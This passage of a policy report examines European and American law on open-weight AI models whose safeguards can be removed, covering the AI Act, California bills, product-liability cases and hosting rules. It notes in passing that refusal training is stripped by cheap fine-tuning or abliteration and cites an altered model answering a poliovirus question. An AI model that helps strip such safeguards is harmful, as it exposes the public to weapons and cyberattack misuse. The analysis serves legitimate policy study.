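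Information on filtering is just as uneven. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text, but none said exactly what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Some filters don't target dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future training. Thinking Machines calls filtering a promising but open research question, and does not say in its post that it filtered Inkling's training data.

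Developers of specialised biology models have been more explicit. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells from its training data. The makers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins and published measurements of the effect. Other researchers have since fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of the abilities the filter was meant to limit.

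## Legal duties on those who release, modify and host models

Most of the filtering and hostile testing that developers reported in 2026 was voluntary. European law requires moped makers to protect speed limiters against tampering by owners, but as of early December 2026 neither the European Union nor any American state expressly requires AI developers to build safeguards that survive modification. The EU's AI Act comes closest, but only for the most powerful models. American states mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. People who strip a model's safeguards and websites that distribute the altered copies have few duties under these laws.

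### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, since 2 August 2025. Its duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and puts it on the European market, even for free. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

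The European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces part of the act, lists the basic duties of providers: to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the first two if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. According to PPC Land, the developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use, and usually by collecting personal data in return for access. None of these four duties concerns safeguards, so the exemption makes little difference to tampering.

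The exemption never covers models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. *Recital 104* says that an open licence is not sufficient reason to exempt these models. Their providers must test them, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

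Computing power is a crude measure of danger. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours. If each processor averaged 400 trillion operations a second, training took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a third of the threshold. The act may therefore not have required OpenAI to test the model, even though it received the most thorough hostile fine-tuning of any open-weight model.

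### Safeguards in the Code of Practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer releases the model. Read strictly, the code would require a developer that publishes weights to have either a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, which no training method has yet reliably provided, or a model that is acceptably safe without one.

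The code does not prescribe a particular safeguard. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, lists refusal training and phased access among the measures that developers must consider. Filtering the training data is another. A developer can also hold back the weights at first, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. The code comes close to requiring a worst-case test, because evaluators should try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could, including by fine-tuning it.

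The European Commission's list of the code's signatories includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as well as xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI are not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, so it is hard to predict how strictly it will apply the act to published weights.

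### When someone who fine-tunes becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, summarises the test as a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission judges this case by case but generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

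Fine-tuning to remove safeguards uses far less computation than the threshold, which is a third of the computation used to train the original model. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight per token. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, operations. The threshold for this model is therefore 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. One of the successful attacks on its TAR-protected version took about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup>, so an attacker would have to do roughly 270,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. At $3 an hour for a data-centre processor, that would cost about $500,000 instead of $2.

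Abliteration involves no training, so it is even further below the threshold. According to Freshfields, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took. Reaching that limit would cost about $7 million at the same price. The limit rises with the size of the model, although larger models usually have more dangerous abilities to expose.

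A high threshold makes sense for the thousands of businesses that adapt models to their own work. But it is based on how much effort went into a change, and removing refusals can greatly increase the risk with very little effort. The case-by-case test could in principle cover such a change, but that is unlikely because the European Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold.

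### California before and after the veto

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered modified copies of models. It applied to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the bill required the developer to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks.

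The duty extended to derivatives, including copies that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anyone who exceeded that limit and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning became the developer of a new model, with duties of their own. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for the cheap changes that remove safeguards. It had to take reasonable care, but did not have to guarantee that no one would succeed in removing them. It also had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications.

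Critics thought the bill would end open releases. An article in Reason argued that companies would keep their models closed because the bill gave no concrete guidance on which safeguards would protect them from liability. A commentary published by LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that developers should be liable even when no one could prove they should have foreseen a specific danger, because developers understand the risks best.

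Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for a different reason. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It has applied since January 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, calls it a pared-down version of SB 1047 that lacks several of the earlier bill's testing and safety requirements. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened it after the industry lobbied them.

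California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Publishing weights counts as releasing a model, but developers don't have to make the safeguards last. The state can penalise a developer that promises in its framework to test a version without refusals and then fails to do so, but developers can leave that test out of their frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from 2027, takes a similar approach.

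The California Legislature's narrower *California AI Transparency Act* is more like the older rules against tampering. It requires companies to put hidden markers in images, video and audio that their AI systems generate. The original version also required them to make licensees keep this function. If a company learned that a licensee had disabled it, the company had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system.

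Revoking a model's licence does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. A business that wants to keep operating legally may comply with the revocation, but someone making fake images to deceive people has little reason to. California's legislature rewrote the licensing duties on 30 September 2026 and extended the law to companies with fewer than a million users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

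Another Californian law, AB 316, bars those who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence in a civil case that it acted autonomously, Tech Policy Press reports. That includes someone who strips a model's safeguards, but a victim still has to identify that person and establish ordinary liability.

### Federal bills and the White House

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. In August 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary testing framework that leaves out open-weight models, Park reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner defended the exemption, arguing that organisations can inspect open models and run them without sending sensitive data to a supplier. It suggested that developers publish hashes, short codes calculated from a file. A hash would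 let a hospital check that it had the original model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using an altered one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. An earlier Senate draft would have overridden those laws, as *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September.

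Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promised emergency powers to stop dangerous models but did not mention open weights. Those powers would be most useful before a developer publishes the weights. Most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

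The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with weights more explicitly. Its July text, since revised, gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold access to a closed model for a year might therefore need a new assessment if it decided to publish the weights.

The July text also addresses the moving baseline that weakens comparisons between open models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information already public in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore could not dismiss the danger of its model's answers just because a rival's published model gives the same ones. Another part of the definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", so developers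 might still try the argument there.

Hobbyists who remove safeguards would escape the bill's main duties, which apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The bill counts fine-tuning towards the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that define a frontier model, but this mainly affects companies that fine-tune models they trained themselves.

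Under an older bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate, deploying a system includes releasing it as open source, so publishing weights clearly counts as deployment. Other lawmakers want more American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a House bill that would promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

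### American liability for altered products

If no specific statute applies, someone harmed by an altered model might sue the original developer under product liability law. American courts have long heard similar claims from workers injured by machines after their employers removed the guards.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a 17-year-old's hand was caught in a plastic-moulding machine. The employer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate to suit its way of working, and there was evidence that the manufacturer knew about such alterations. New York's highest court still ruled for the manufacturer, holding that a maker is not responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Lawyers call this the substantial-alteration defence.

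New York's courts later limited the defence. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court let the claim proceed because a jury could find that the maker had deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost a hand and part of an arm in a meat grinder whose guard had been removed. Hobart knew customers removed these guards. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn users about the danger even if the alteration defeats a claim that the design was defective.

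Other states give manufacturers less protection. New Jersey's highest court held in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984) that a manufacturer may be liable if it could have foreseen an alteration and could have designed the machine to prevent the resulting danger.

Under *Robinson*, an AI developer could argue that the person who removed the model's refusals had destroyed a safety feature. A victim could cite *Lopez* and reply that the developer published the weights so that people could modify them. This reply is not conclusive, since a developer can invite businesses to fine-tune a model on customer emails without inviting them to remove its refusals. But the developer cannot easily claim that it didn't expect people to modify the model.

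A duty to warn would help less with models than with meat grinders. The worker using the grinder did not know about the danger and could have avoided it if warned. Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards knows what they are doing, and the victim of the resulting cyberattack never sees the model's documentation. A warning could still help a company that doesn't realise ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

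Before the question of alteration arises, victims may also have to persuade a court that a free file of numbers is a product, and that the developer, as well as the criminal who used the file, caused the harm. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

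The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly covers software, including AI. Models put on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which left unclear whether software was covered.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model would usually qualify. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid service might not, because the release may count as commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software.

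A developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. This defence looks strong if someone later removed the model's refusals, but the claimant could answer that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were too easy to remove. The court would then have to decide how much safety the public was entitled to expect, given the uses the developer could reasonably foresee.

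Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as its manufacturer. This could apply to a business that removes a model's refusals and sells access to it. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and either increases the risk or creates a new hazard. The test sets no minimum amount of computing, so two hours of fine-tuning could be enough.

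If a developer tests its model without safeguards before release, it has foreseen their removal. Under this wording, a company that sells a version without safeguards could then argue that its modification was not substantial and that it is not the manufacturer. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted one company's careful testing to protect another that removes the safeguards, but a court would have to find a way around the definition to avoid this result.

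The directive also excludes some of the most likely losses. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. If attackers used an altered model to shut down a hospital's computers, an injured patient might have a claim under the directive, but the hospital would not.

The Commission had proposed a second directive, on AI liability, that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

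### Hosts of altered models

Most altered models reach their users through a few websites, so a duty on hosts could affect many copies at once. But existing law gives hosts considerable protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal uploads unless it knows about them and fails to act quickly. American law shields websites from most civil claims over what their users upload. A language model without refusals is not generally illegal, so a host that receives a complaint about one usually has no duty to remove it.

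From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly offering AI systems that don't include the state's required disclosures in the content they generate, according to LexBlog. The California Legislature defines a hosting platform as any website or application that offers an AI system's code or weights for download. If someone uploads an image generator after removing its hidden markers, a host that knows this must stop offering it.

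The word "knowingly" protects hosts that store millions of files, but it also gives them a reason not to inspect those files closely. The required markers apply to images, video and audio, so the rule does not cover a text model that will help plan a cyberattack.

Hosts also set their own rules. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-model website Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported that July. One host's ban can make a model harder to find, but it achieves much less if users can move the file to another host within minutes.

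### Bans on particular tools

Legislators can also ban a tool because of its purpose. In its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, the British government proposed making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence covers any program or file made or adapted for this use. Like section 203(a)(3) of the American Clean Air Act, the offence applies to people who supply the means of doing harm, so prosecutors can act before anyone uses the tool.

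The words "made or adapted" separate an altered model from the general image generator it came from. This distinction works well here because no ordinary customer needs a generator specialised in such images. A similar ban on language models without refusals would also affect security testers, researchers and novelists. Legislators would have to define the forbidden purpose much more narrowly, perhaps as criminal hacking, and many sellers would then describe their models as research tools.

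American federal law on intimate images published without consent mainly targets the images rather than the models that make them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal helps victims without requiring anyone to decide what a model is for, but the model remains available to make more images.

### Arguments for and against a design duty

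Governments could instead require developers to build models whose safeguards are hard to remove. As with mopeds, there are few makers and many potential tamperers. A developer can do the most to prevent misuse before it publishes the weights, but it may do too little if the harm falls on others.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for strict controls on AI, would make developers of high-capability models liable for harm without proof of carelessness. Its definition of these models includes abilities gained through later fine-tuning. The group argues that this would give companies a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. Unlike a list of approved safeguards, liability would not go out of date when attackers changed their methods. But courts would still have to decide which harms to attribute to the model, and a company might go bankrupt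 before paying for a catastrophe.

The strongest practical objection to requiring tamper-resistant safeguards is that developers don't know how to comply, because published defences have repeatedly failed against modest changes to the attack. If a law required safeguards to survive any fine-tuning, the developer of a highly capable model could safely comply only by withholding the weights. A developer required to make only reasonable efforts might add a weak defence and document it to show compliance.

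A duty to test a model with its safeguards removed would avoid that problem. Developers already know how to remove refusals, and they could withhold a model that proved too dangerous without them. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the government's reviews should include open models even though people can easily remove their safeguards. The article cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and got an answer. The instructions may not have worked, so the test would have to check what the model can actually help someone do.

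Open-source advocates worry about duties that assume a company controls its product forever. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should match what each party knows and controls. California similarly revised its age-check law to exempt distributors of operating systems whose licences let anyone copy and modify them. The same principle is a good reason not to make AI developers monitor every copy of a model, but a poor reason to exempt them from testing it before release, when they still have full control.

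A design duty could also favour companies that sell only closed models. During the summer, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open weights and asking for targeted rules instead of sweeping restrictions. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign, and accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while wanting to ban what makes such models useful. Anthropic has published no open-weight models, so it would lose less from strict rules than Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models.

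On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open weights, partly because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A rule that applied only to models above a certain level of danger would preserve most of that benefit. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised officials to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and restrict weights only if the risks became significant enough. Models have since become far more capable, so evidence from 2024 is a poor guide to whether they have crossed such a threshold.

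Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese companies the global default for open weights and argues for legal protection for American developers. If only American companies had to meet a design duty, users could download a Chinese model instead. The AI Act applies to foreign providers that put models on the European market, but the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in Europe.

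Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on published weights can work only at certain chokepoints. Governments still have power over domestic hosts, cloud companies and businesses that use foreign models. They could bar these companies from offering a model that had failed a safety test. That would make the model less convenient to obtain and run, but it would not stop someone who already had the file and a suitable computer from using it.
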